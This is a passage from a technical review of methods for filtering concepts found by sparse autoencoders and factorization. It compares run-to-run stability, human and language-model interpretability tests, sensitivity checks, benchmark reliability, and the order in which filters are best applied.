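where $\Lambda$ is a small correction that lets the directions leave the hull slightly. The version with this correction is called RA-SAE. Fel and colleagues tested it on the image network DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts per dictionary. They define stability as the average similarity between two runs after one-to-one matching. Semi-NMF, one of the methods they compared it with, allows negative entries in the concept vectors but not in their amounts. Convex-NMF builds its vectors from weighted averages of the data.

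| Method | Stability | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| ReLU SAE | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| RA-SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex-NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |

RA-SAE matches the stability of the factorizations and explains as much variance as TopK. But the published code initializes each direction at one of the K-means centres, always in the same order. If all runs used the same centres, they also started from the same dictionary, which would account for some of their agreement. Rerunning K-means for each seed, or shuffling the centres, would show how much.

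A separate test doesn't have this problem. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and measured how accurately each object's presence could be detected from its single best concept. With DINOv2, accuracy was 94% for RA-SAE and 81% for TopK. Always answering "absent" would be 80% accurate with a set of 20 objects, so the lead is substantial. It may be limited to images, however, because Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get archetypal SAEs to reconstruct activations competitively on text.

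### Penalising large weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds a small multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the SAE's loss. Many combinations of weights rebuild the activations about equally well, and the penalty favours those with small weights. With this penalty, the share of live features found in all three runs of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M rose from under 2% to about 35% by Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

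Most of this increase comes from the drop in live features. With 40 active features per position, the penalty reduced them from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features roughly doubled, from 328 (2% of 16,384) to 595 (35% of 1,699), while the percentage grew more than tenfold. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an SAE with about 1,500 features and no penalty would learn similar features, but they didn't test this.

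They also report that adding a feature's direction to the model's activations changed the generated text in the expected way in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty, compared with 6.3% without it. These figures cover only features with a valid description. All 300 features sampled without the penalty had one, but only 185 of the 300 sampled with it did. If features without a description count as failures, the success rate with the penalty is 8.0%, which is not clearly better than 6.3%. The penalty filters features during training, but those without a valid description still have to be removed afterward.

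### ConSDL

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trace much of the inconsistency to the SAE's encoder, which must compute every feature's strength in a single step. Suppose two features have directions with a similarity of 0.6, and an activation consists of only the first feature at strength 1. An encoder that takes the dot product with each direction gets 1 for the first feature and 0.6 for the second. Training then adjusts the second direction to fit an input that doesn't contain the second feature.

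Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation $x$, it searches for the strengths $a$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Da - b \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j, \qquad a_j \ge 0$$

where $D$ is the current dictionary and $b$ a constant offset. The search takes many small steps, and in the example it gives the second feature a strength of 0. The penalty also makes the strengths too small. If the true strength of a single active feature is 4 and $\lambda$ is 1, the minimum is at 3. ConSDL therefore drops the penalty once it knows which features are active, and adjusts their strengths again. Only then does it update the dictionary.

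Without further measures, many directions would converge and become duplicates. ConSDL discourages this with a penalty on features that are active together. For each active feature $j$ in input $i$, it finds the most similar other active feature, with similarity $s_{i,j}$, and adds the average of

$$(s_{i,j} - \mu)^2$$

over all cases in which the similarity exceeds a margin $\mu$. With a margin of 0.5, a pair with a similarity of 0.9 costs 0.16 and a pair at 0.4 costs nothing. Features that are never active together don't incur the penalty, so it doesn't prevent a concept from splitting into parts that take turns.

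Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on artificial data with 768 dimensions. Their 16 settings differed in the number of planted features, from 3,072 to 12,288, and in how unequal the features' frequencies were. ConSDL recovered the planted directions almost perfectly in all 16. When all features were equally frequent, the average similarity between TopK's directions and the planted ones fell from 0.98 with 3,072 features to 0.18 with 12,288. Searching for better strengths after training didn't help TopK in the hardest cases, because its dictionary was already wrong.

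The same experiments tested whether consistency across runs indicates that features are correct. Across methods and settings, similarity between runs correlated at 0.90 with similarity to the planted directions. For the features' strengths, the correlation was 0.99. If two runs each find a vector with a similarity of 0.95 to the true one, the two vectors must have a similarity of at least 2 × 0.95² - 1 = 0.805 to each other. But runs can also agree and be wrong, because they can all make the same mistake. For example, if the sparsity penalty always causes a feature for "snake" to absorb part of "begins with s", the incomplete letter feature will reappear in every run.

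These correlations also compare whole dictionaries, but a filter has to judge single features. Gerasimov and colleagues' planted test partly addresses this problem, since the features that reappeared were also the ones that matched the planted directions.

On activations from two image networks and two small language models, the average similarity between ConSDL runs was 0.84. This is 17.6% above the average of six types of SAE, but only 1.9% above the best of them. Its lead over the best competitor was larger for the strengths, at 13.3%. Single ConSDL features identified the content of images and texts about as well as single features from the best SAEs. The search makes ConSDL slower to train, and Choi and colleagues haven't tested it on models with billions of parameters.

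### How duplicates inflate consistency

Choi and colleagues also trained ConSDL without its similarity penalty, and the runs agreed more closely. For the image network CLIP, the average similarity between runs was 0.85 without the penalty and 0.78 with it. But 5,564 of the 12,288 directions learned without the penalty were duplicates, compared with one when the penalty was used. After they removed the duplicates, the similarity between runs dropped for the version without the penalty and stayed high for the full method.

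Candidates should go through the merging step described earlier before their consistency is measured, because duplicates can inflate the average similarity. In an extreme case, eight of the ten directions from each run are copies of "wheel" and the other two are different in every run. The copies match perfectly and the other two have a similarity of 0 to everything, so the average is 0.8. Merging the copies leaves three concepts, of which one reappears, so the average falls to 0.33.

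### Clustering and factorization

The high stability of Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF on DINOv2 may also be partly due to duplicates. In both, the most similar pair of directions within a dictionary had a similarity of 0.999. A single pair is weak evidence, and the published figures don't include a score computed without duplicates.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, had earlier compared K-means, NMF and PCA on different subsets of the data. They used the last layer of three image classifiers and measured the distance between matched concept vectors, so lower scores are better. K-means scored 0.04–0.08, NMF 0.14–0.17 and PCA 0.38–0.43. The comparison favours K-means, because activations of a single class are very similar in the last layer, so even unrelated cluster centres will be close together.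 PCA's directions are at right angles to one another, so a wrong match raises the score much more. Dividing each score by the score for randomly paired concepts would make the methods easier to compare.

K-means can still vary between runs. *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization* (2017) attributes this to poor starting centres and to small changes in the data. A common remedy, k-means++, picks a random data point as the first centre, then picks each later centre with a probability proportional to the point's squared distance from the nearest existing centre. The centres therefore start well apart, and the results vary less.

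Fixing the starting point removes the variation, but then a rerun with a new seed tests nothing. *CPG-PAD* (2026), which describes a system that detects fake faces shown to a camera, uses Semi-NMF with a fixed K-means start and acknowledges that its three seeds add no variation. It instead tests a change in one of the method's settings. The average similarity was 97.1% for the top five of 15 concepts, 93.7% for the top ten and 84.4% for all 15, compared with 5.5% for random vectors. The last five must therefore average about 66%, which is below the usual threshold for a match.

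The number of concepts also affects NMF's stability. *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025) splits a set of face photos in half, adds noise to one half and factorizes both from the same seed. With 36 components, many of the face parts match between the halves, but this agreement gradually disappears as the number rises to 72. A user of ICE or CRAFT could run the same test on a class's activations and stop adding concepts when the concepts from the two halves begin to differ.

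Averaging activations over the image before extraction may also help. In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) trained vectors for concepts such as "head" and "legs" 15 times each. In the object detector YOLOv5, the average similarity between runs was 0.86–0.98 when they averaged over all positions first, and 0.35–0.71 when they kept every position. Vectors that keep every position have far more entries than the 80 training examples can determine. The researchers supplied examples of each concept, so the benefit for automatic discovery is likely but untested.

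Mikriukov and colleagues also found vectors that were consistent between runs but recognised the concept poorly. In the deepest layer they tested in ResNet-50, they averaged over channels, keeping only the positions, and got vectors with a similarity of 0.976 between runs but an F1 score of only 0.423 for recognising the concept. Averaging over positions instead gave a lower similarity of 0.869 but an F1 score of 0.960. They multiply similarity by F1, which gives 0.41 when averaging over channels and 0.83 when averaging over positions.

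## Judging concepts with people and language models

A concept can reappear in every run and still mean nothing to the person reading the explanation. Researchers can test this directly by showing people examples of the concept. This is too slow for a dictionary with 100,000 features, so human tests mainly help to calibrate automatic ones. If a language model's ratings match people's ratings on a few dozen concepts, researchers have some reason to use the model to rate the rest.

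### Finding the intruder and naming the concept

In an intruder test, participants look at several examples of one concept and one example of something else, and pick the odd one out. They can do this reliably only if the concept's examples visibly have something in common.

Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to find the one image in each set of six that didn't belong. Half the questions tested ACE's concepts and half tested concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants were right 99% of the time for ACE and 97% for the hand-labelled concepts, compared with 17% for guessing. Both scores are too close to perfect for the test to rank the two sets of concepts. The test also covered only 15 ACE concepts. If 5% of ACE's concepts were incoherent, a random sample of 15 would contain none of them 46% of the time.

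A second experiment tested whether the concepts were meaningful to people. Participants chose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, and picked the concept 95.6% of the time. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% of the descriptions used one of the two most common words. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". People agreed that the segments belonged together but not on how specific the name should be, so a filter that required everyone to use the same word would drop good concepts.

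To calibrate a filter, it is better to test every concept a method returns, including the bad ones. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) did this for text. For every concept that each method extracted in seven tasks, participants looked for the intruder among four highlighted passages. Three people answered each question.

### Matching examples to concepts

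Bianchi and colleagues tested ABC with a matching game. Participants looked at one image and chose which of three groups of five images showed the same concept. If they chose two groups and one was right, they got half a point. Each person answered 20 questions about ABC's concepts and 20 about CRAFT's. The researchers excluded one of the 217 participants for scoring below chance. The other 216 averaged 94.9% for ABC and 69.3% for CRAFT, and machine learning experts did no better than the other participants.

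The user study of HU-MCD was harder. Grobrügge and colleagues highlighted one region of an image and asked 41 people which of five concepts from the same class it belonged to. Judging by the percentages, each method received 205 answers, or five per person. The researchers also asked for a short description of each recognisable concept and compared the descriptions by the cosine similarity of their word vectors.

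| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Recognisable concepts with a unique description | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts of a class | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

For MCD, descriptions of different concepts were almost as similar as different people's descriptions of the same concept. An intruder test can miss this kind of redundancy if the intruder comes from an unrelated concept.

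ACE scored 99% in its own intruder test but only 43% here. The tasks differ in several ways, and five concepts from one class are probably much harder to tell apart than a concept and an intruder. A cutoff from one human test therefore can't be reused in another unless the wrong answers are equally hard to rule out.

### What these studies can't say about filters

None of these user studies varies only the filter. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that CRAFT scored lower than ABC because its random crops produced confusing examples and some of its concepts overlapped, so ABC's higher score may be due as much to its crops as to its filter. HU-MCD changes the segments and the masking, so its study can't isolate the effect of a filter either.

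*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) tests the effect of removing individual filters from models whose concepts are written phrases. Removing the filter for overly similar concepts increased the number of concepts in the ImageNet model from 4,380 to 6,515 and lowered its accuracy from 71.9% to 70.9%. One of the filters' two aims was to make the models easier to interpret, but the experiment measured only accuracy and the number of concepts.

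A fairly simple direct test would be to run ABC once, mix the concepts it keeps with those it drops, and use both in an intruder test without telling participants which is which. If participants did equally well on both groups, the filter would be discarding coherent concepts.

### Giving the intruder test to a language model

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) gave the same intruder test to people and language models. Each question had four short texts that activated an SAE feature and one that didn't, with the active words highlighted. The four activating texts came from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, and the questions together covered all ten.

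The researchers were the human participants. They found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features of a small language model, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those of the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5.

That correlation is high, given how noisy the human scores are. People answered about 10 to 20 questions per feature, and only eight for some. With eight questions, a feature with a true score of 50% has a standard error of 18 percentage points. The choice of model also matters. Llama 3.1 8B's scores had a correlation of only 0.64 with people's, and a method that needs much less compute, which compares the texts' activations in a small embedding model, reached 0.48.

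### Auto-interpretation step by step

The usual automatic test adds a written description. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard collection of tests for SAEs, computes the auto-interpretation score in this way:

1. Run a large amount of text through the model and collect passages that activate the feature. Some are those with the strongest activations, and the rest come from a random draw that favours strong activations.
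2. Highlight the active words and have a language model write a description of what they share.
3. Put together 14 test passages: two with the strongest activations, two from the weighted draw, and ten random ones.
4. Shuffle them and give them to a second language model, the judge, along with the description. The judge predicts which passages activate the feature.
5. Compute the share of correct predictions.

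A user can filter features by keeping those that score above a cutoff. The cutoff has to be high because ten of the 14 passages are random. If none of those ten activates the feature, a judge that always answers "inactive" scores 10/14 = 0.71, and one that recognises only the two strongest passages scores 12/14 = 0.86. With a cutoff of 0.9, a feature passes only if the judge makes at most one wrong prediction. The score would be easier to interpret if it were the average of the accuracy on active passages and the accuracy on inactive ones, since always answering "inactive" would then score 0.5.

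### How often judges agree with people

Agreement between people and a language model can vary greatly with the measure used. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated GPT-5-mini's judging task for 30 features. They agreed with the model on 97.3% of individual predictions, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. This can happen if most passages are obviously unrelated to the description. Everyone gets those right, so the scores depend on the few difficult ones.

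*From Input to Output* (2026) measures agreement on pass decisions, the kind of judgment a filter needs. Its system proposes what a feature does, and a language model rates the proposal. On 40 features, the automatic decisions agreed with one person's 95.0% of the time and with another's 92.5%. The two people agreed with each other on 92.5%. But in a larger test on 250 features, the original judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a replacement, GPT-5.6-Sol, agreed on only 80.4% of pass decisions. The results therefore seem to depend on the choice of judge, despite the close agreement with people in the smaller test.

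*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reports the least encouraging comparison. A panel of three psychologists assessed 723 candidate features, and a language model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, assessed them independently. The psychologists discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

| | Psychologists kept | Psychologists dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Language model kept | 103 | 183 |
| Language model dropped | 35 | 402 |

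The language model found 75% of the features that the psychologists kept, but only 36% of its own picks were among them. Overall, the two agreed on 70% of the candidates. Much of this would happen by chance, because both dropped most of the list. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both made their choices independently at the same overall rates. With $p_o = 0.70$ and $p_e = 0.56$, kappa is 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If the model filtered the features first, the experts would have to read only 286 of the 723, but they would miss a quarter of the good ones.

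### Two hundred published features

Neuronpedia is a public website with automatically written descriptions of SAE features. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (August 2026) wanted to use these descriptions as training data and first checked 200 features by hand. They chose the features at random from one dictionary of about 262,000 for layer 31 of the language model Gemma 3 27B.

For 155 of the 200 features, the strongest examples had no sufficiently coherent pattern. The other 45 were coherent, but the description was accurate for only 23 of them, or 11.5% of the sample. Allowing for sampling error, the share of such features in the whole dictionary is probably between 8% and 17%. It could be very different for other layers, models or types of SAE. The researchers also noticed that good features were more common near the start of the dictionary, which fits the Matryoshka design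 of these SAEs.

The 22 coherent features with inaccurate descriptions are a problem for any filter based on auto-interpretation, because a low score can mean either a bad concept or a bad description of a good one. In this sample, a filter that required an accurate description would drop about half of the coherent features. Having a language model write new descriptions first would keep some of them.

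Meng and colleagues then built a filter that scores these problems separately. A language model gets up to 12 of the feature's strongest examples, with the most active word marked, and makes three judgements:

- How consistent the marked words are in meaning or function, from 1 to 5, ignoring the description.
- How specific the description is, from 1 to 5.
- Which of the examples the description fits.

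A feature passes the first stage if it scores at least 3 on both scales and its description fits at least 75% of the examples. The second stage uses at most eight examples and requires at least 4 on both scales and a fit of 87.5%, or seven out of eight. The specificity score matters because a description that lists unrelated words could fit every example. The researchers checked 50 feature–description pairs that passed and found the examples generally coherent and the descriptions consistent with them. They don't report a similar check of rejected features, so we don't know how many good ones the filter drops.

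### Feature sensitivity

All these tests start from text that activates the feature, so they can't detect feature absorption, where a feature should be active but isn't.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for such gaps by giving a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and having it write ten new ones with the same properties. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. They don't give the language model a description of the feature, because in early trials a description made the new passages less likely to activate it. Sensitivity therefore measures how often a feature responds to text like its examples, which doesn't always match its published description.

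In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most of the features tested had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with an auto-interpretation score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Each feature was tested on only ten passages, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 has a 3% chance of scoring 0.5 or less. Its chance of scoring 0.2 or less is under one in 10,000, so the 23 lowest scores are hard to explain by chance.

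The new passages could also have been poor imitations. To check this, annotators rated 62 passages that had failed to activate the feature they were written for, mixed with real examples and passages written for other features. They didn't know which was which. They rated 79% of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real examples.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 with a million. These averages include only features that had at least 15 examples in two million words or word pieces and still responded when the examples were shortened. In the million-feature dictionaries, 79% of features didn't qualify.

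A feature that is active on every text would have a perfect sensitivity of 1, so a filter also needs to test specificity. Low sensitivity isn't always a reason to drop a feature. If a more specific feature is active on the texts that the first one misses, it makes more sense to group the two.

### Reading concepts from the weights

Running a judge on every feature is expensive. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead look for meaning in the model's weights, without running any text through the model. A language model ends with a matrix $W_U$ that turns the last activation into a score for every word or word piece it could produce next. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, then

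$$\ell_i = \mathrm{Norm}(d_i)\, W_U$$

lists how strongly the feature promotes each word, where Norm is the rescaling that the model applies before this last step. For one feature of Gemma 2 9B, the top ten words included "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". The calculation skips any layers between the feature and the output, so it captures only the feature's direct effect.

A feature counts as semantic if its top ten words are spelled similarly, the model represents those words similarly, and the feature's effect is concentrated on a few of its top 100 words. Liu and Deng set the threshold for each test at the median value in a layer two thirds of the way through the model. On average across layers, about 24% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B.

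They then gave Llama 3 70B the top five words of each feature and asked whether they expressed one coherent meaning. Its answers agreed with the classifier 92% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.83. However, the sample contained only features that passed all three tests or failed all three. Agreement is likely to be lower on features that pass one or two, which a filter also has to judge. Llama also based its answers on the same word lists as the classifier, so the result doesn't show that the features respond to those words in real text.

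The spelling test is a questionable requirement. "Trust" and "trusted" have a spelling similarity of 0.71, but "freezer" and "ice" only 0.14. A feature that promotes the names of many different animals could fail the test even though its meaning is obvious.

Features that fail can also be important to the model. Liu and Deng identified features that steer attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. In at least 88% of pairs, removing such a feature changed the targeted attention more than removing a comparable feature did. Many features without a readable word list steer attention, so the classifier is better suited to finding features with an obvious meaning than to deciding which ones to delete.

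Whether a feature passes also depends on whether it is judged by the model's output words or its input words. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early features passed when judged by the words they promote, but many passed when Liu and Deng compared the vectors that detect the features with the model's input words.

### Descriptions that are too broad

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an example from earlier work in which a feature responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covered every use of "stop" still scored well. Random test passages rarely reveal this mistake. If 2% of passages contain the word "stop", there is an 82% chance that ten random passages all lack it. The test needs passages that fit the description but don't activate the feature, such as ones containing "bus stop".

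Even a correct description may fit many features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) analysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features. These came from 18 layers of two language models, so they aren't all duplicates, and some of the experts' notes add distinctions such as "algebra contexts". The usual score can't reflect this overlap because it is calculated for each feature separately.

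McCann proposes testing whether a description distinguishes a feature $f$ from the $k$ features that are most often active on the same texts. For each such neighbour $g$, the judge compares a passage $t^+$ that activates only $f$ with a passage $t^-$ that activates only $g$:

$$S_{\mathrm{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{g} P\big[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big]$$

$J$ is the judge's probability that a passage activates a feature with this description. If "plural nouns" fits both features equally well, the score is about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs of passages for each, the test takes 64 judgements per feature. McCann didn't try the test with a language model.

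A proposal that takes fewer resources divides the usual score by the number of features with the same label. This is too harsh for a filter, because any cutoff above 0.5 would drop all 593 features that share a label, however good they are. It would be better to first ask for a more precise description.

### Judges that get only the strongest examples

Descriptions usually rely on a feature's strongest activations, which are the easiest to understand. In the intruder test by Paulo and Belrose, people scored 78% on examples from the top tenth of the activation range, compared with 65% overall.

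The researchers also tested whether weak activations mean the same thing as strong ones. All five texts now activated the feature, but four came from the top tenth and one from the bottom. Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time, compared with the roughly 20% expected if strength made no difference to meaning. Some features may represent a matter of degree, such as how cold something is, while others may respond strongly to one thing and weakly to various others.

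A filter that checks only the strongest examples can't distinguish these cases. The filter in *SAEVerbalizer* has this limitation, and so do human tests that use only a concept's most typical images. Sampling from the whole range of activation strengths avoids this limitation but requires more judgements.

### Unfamiliar concepts

People may recognise a pattern they can't put into words. Paulo and Belrose therefore count a feature as interpretable if people can intuitively tell which texts activate it, and their intruder test doesn't require a description of the feature. But Claude mostly scored features lower than people did, so a filter based on its scores would drop some features that people understand.

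High sensitivity can be a sign that a low auto-interpretation score is wrong. When Tian and colleagues inspected features with high sensitivity and low scores, they mostly found recognisable patterns and attributed the low scores to noise in the automatic scoring. A feature can also seem insensitive because the language model failed to identify its pattern and so couldn't write new examples of it. The human check can't rule this out because it included only features with an auto-interpretation score of at least 0.9.

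Whether a concept looks like noise also depends on who is judging. Expertise in machine learning made no difference in ABC's matching game, but the game was about familiar things, roosters and churches. For a network that detects skin cancer, dermatologists may recognize a pattern that means nothing to other people. Before using a language model to filter specialized concepts, researchers could test it on ones that specialists have already confirmed and count how many it rejects.

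## Where the tests disagree and how to combine them

Studies that apply several tests to the same SAEs mostly find weak agreement between the tests. For example, a concept can have an accurate description but little effect when amplified in the model. A filter therefore needs more than one kind of evidence, not just the test that is easiest to run, and the order of its steps affects which concepts it keeps.

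### Interpretability and steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five types of SAE and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by the average auto-interpretation score. They measured usefulness by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to push the generated text towards a concept. A language model gave each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these ratings.

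They then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and -1 for opposite ones. Tau was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for SAEs with about 50 active features (0.54). With 520 or 820 active features, tau was slightly negative but not clearly different from zero.

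Many features hardly steer at all, so Wang and colleagues tried to select those that do. They amplify one feature and compare the model's next-word probabilities before and after, using

$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \ln p_j$$

where the sum covers the $k$ most likely words. They prefer features that change $C_k$ the most in either direction. Selection raised the average steering score from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, depending on the model. Part of this gain may come from the procedure, because they tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

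After selection, tau fell to -0.069, and Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability and usefulness diverge even further among the most effective features. But this tau measures how interpretability relates to the percentage gain from selection, not to the steering score after selection. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.20 and a more interpretable one's from 0.20 to 0.40. Both gain 100%, so interpretability doesn't predict the gain, but the more interpretable SAE still has twice the steering score.

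### Disagreement over individual features

A filter has to choose among features of the same SAE, and the tests agree poorly on those too. Tian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between sensitivity and auto-interpretation score across about 2,000 features of Gemma 2 2B. Sensitivity had almost no correlation with a feature's frequency (-0.06) or its similarity to the closest other direction (0.06), so neither of these easily computed measures can replace it.

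Reproducibility and interpretability agree somewhat better. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have a perfect description score. But many of the features that Paulo and Belrose found in only one run also scored well.

Tests of effect and reproducibility can disagree sharply. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks features by how much the model's predictions change when each one is removed. In GPT-2, only 5.5% of the top 50 features were shared between SAEs, compared with 46.6% of the whole dictionary. A filter that kept the top 50 and then required a match would leave about three features. This is probably because features tied to massive activations (a few values far larger than the rest) dominate the top of the ranking. Excluding the 2.26% of live features most aligned with the main direction of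 variation cut the average effect of the top 50 from 0.097 to 0.013.

A feature can also predict an outcome without influencing it. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) examines features that predict a language model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions. As the researchers increased the steering strength, the effect grew consistently in 51.8% of cases for one selected group of features and in 46.6% for random active features.

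Even a single test can give the same feature different scores when its procedure changes. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), average auto-interpretation scores were stable under most changes to the procedure, but the scores of individual features were not. Rewording the descriptions hardly changed which features scored highest, while switching to a similar collection of texts changed this more. A filter that keeps the top 1,000 features could therefore return a different list with the same average score.

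### An audit of the benchmarks

Researchers often judge a filter or a new type of SAE by its scores on SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits six of these scores by rerunning each one five times on the same SAE and tracking the scores as SAEs train. It also takes 35 SAEs trained on artificial activations with 16,384 planted features and compares each SAE's scores with how well that SAE recovers the planted directions.

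Two of the scores measure the effect of removing features. Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which all doctors are men. It removes the features most linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features that matter most to one class and checks whether classifiers for other classes still work.

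| Score | Smallest reliable difference between two single runs | Correlation with recovery of planted directions |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-interpretation | 0.016 | Not testable on artificial data |
| Probing, one feature | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | 0.086 | -0.64 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 features | 0.039 | 0.60 |

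With 10 features removed, the correlation for targeted probe perturbation was -0.03. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect SAE, built from the planted features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as training progressed, so an untrained SAE would score higher than a trained one. The audit recommends against using either metric.

Rankings from different scores had an average correlation of 0.44 when the SAEs were very different and only 0.08 when they were similar. Each comparison covered four kinds of SAE, so these figures are rough. Still, among the similar SAEs, only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants beyond chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

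The filtered and unfiltered versions of an SAE are similar, so they are hard to tell apart by score. If a filter raises the average auto-interpretation score from 0.84 to 0.85 in a single run, the difference is within the noise. But low noise alone doesn't make a score useful. On photos, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that the MonoSemanticity score barely distinguished trained SAEs from an untrained one or from random activations, while scores that match features to human-labelled concepts did distinguish them.

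### A complete filter, from 65,536 features to 844 concepts

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a new language model that receives a list of concepts through a separate channel, so that users can steer it by changing the list. The concepts come from an SAE with 65,536 features for layer 22 of the language model Gemma 3 4B. More than 1,000 of these features were active in an average segment of 128 word pieces, far too many for the list, so they filtered the SAE's dictionary.

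| Stage | What it removes or merges | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency limits and language-model review | Features active in under 0.001% or over 50% of segments, and features judged inconsistent or low-level | 16,261 features |
| First clustering | Near-synonyms | 4,304 clusters |
| Second clustering | Separate clusters for related concepts | 1,714 clusters |
| Selection for coverage | Clusters that add little coverage within a limit of 100 active per segment | 844 clusters, containing 7,208 features |

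The upper frequency limit is stricter than it looks because a segment counts as active if the feature is active at even one position. A feature that is active at 1% of positions, independently of each other, will be active in $1 - 0.99^{128} = 72\%$ of segments and fail. Real activity tends to cluster, which lowers this figure, but the limit could still remove many ordinary features. It could also remove useful ones like those Sun and colleagues found among frequently active features.

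For the review, GPT-5.6 Luna read each feature's description and strongest examples. Castillo and colleagues checked 150 features by hand and agreed with Luna about 80% of the time. But the first stage keeps only a quarter of the dictionary, and if people would also keep a quarter, a model that rejected everything would agree with them 75% of the time. At 80% agreement, if Luna wrongly keeps as many features as it wrongly rejects, people would reject about 40% of the features it kept.

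The clustering compares features by their descriptions, so it may merge two features described as "plural nouns" even if Gemma uses them differently, and it may separate two almost parallel directions if their descriptions differ. Castillo and colleagues rewrote the descriptions before clustering because many of the published ones were empty or wrong. The largest final cluster has 176 members.

The last stage adds clusters one at a time, choosing those that best cover the training texts. It reached a coverage of 0.643, compared with 0.613 for dropping the most frequent clusters. It also discarded 9,053 features that had passed the review. It dropped them to keep the list within its length limit, so they weren't necessarily noisy.

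None of the stages tests whether a feature affects Gemma's predictions, reappears in another training run, or fails to activate on texts where it should. None compares the features with random ones either. Not testing for effects on Gemma's predictions matters little here, because the new model learns to depend on whatever concepts it receives, but it would matter a great deal to someone using the same 844 clusters to explain Gemma.

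### An order for combining filters

Cheap filters should generally come first, but some tests give wrong answers unless another step has already happened. A sensible order is:

1. Remove inactive candidates. Counting activations takes one pass through a sample of data. Rare but active candidates stay on the list.
2. Merge duplicates. Comparing vectors requires no further runs of the network.
3. Test coherence against randomly chosen examples. If a candidate contains two tight groups, split it and repeat the merging step.
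4. Test the effect on predictions against random directions that change the activations by the same amount.
5. Repeat the discovery with new seeds, apply the same merging to each run, and look for matches.

Merging has to come before the test of effect, because duplicates can compensate for each other, and before any count of how often repeated runs select a concept. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) describes vote splitting, which occurs because the lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero, tends to select only one of several highly correlated variables. If ten runs alternate between two wheel features, each feature is selected about five times. A filter that requires eight selections would drop both, although every run selected a wheel. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) likewise finds that selection by repeated runs keeps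 few variables when many are correlated, and that the result predicts poorly.

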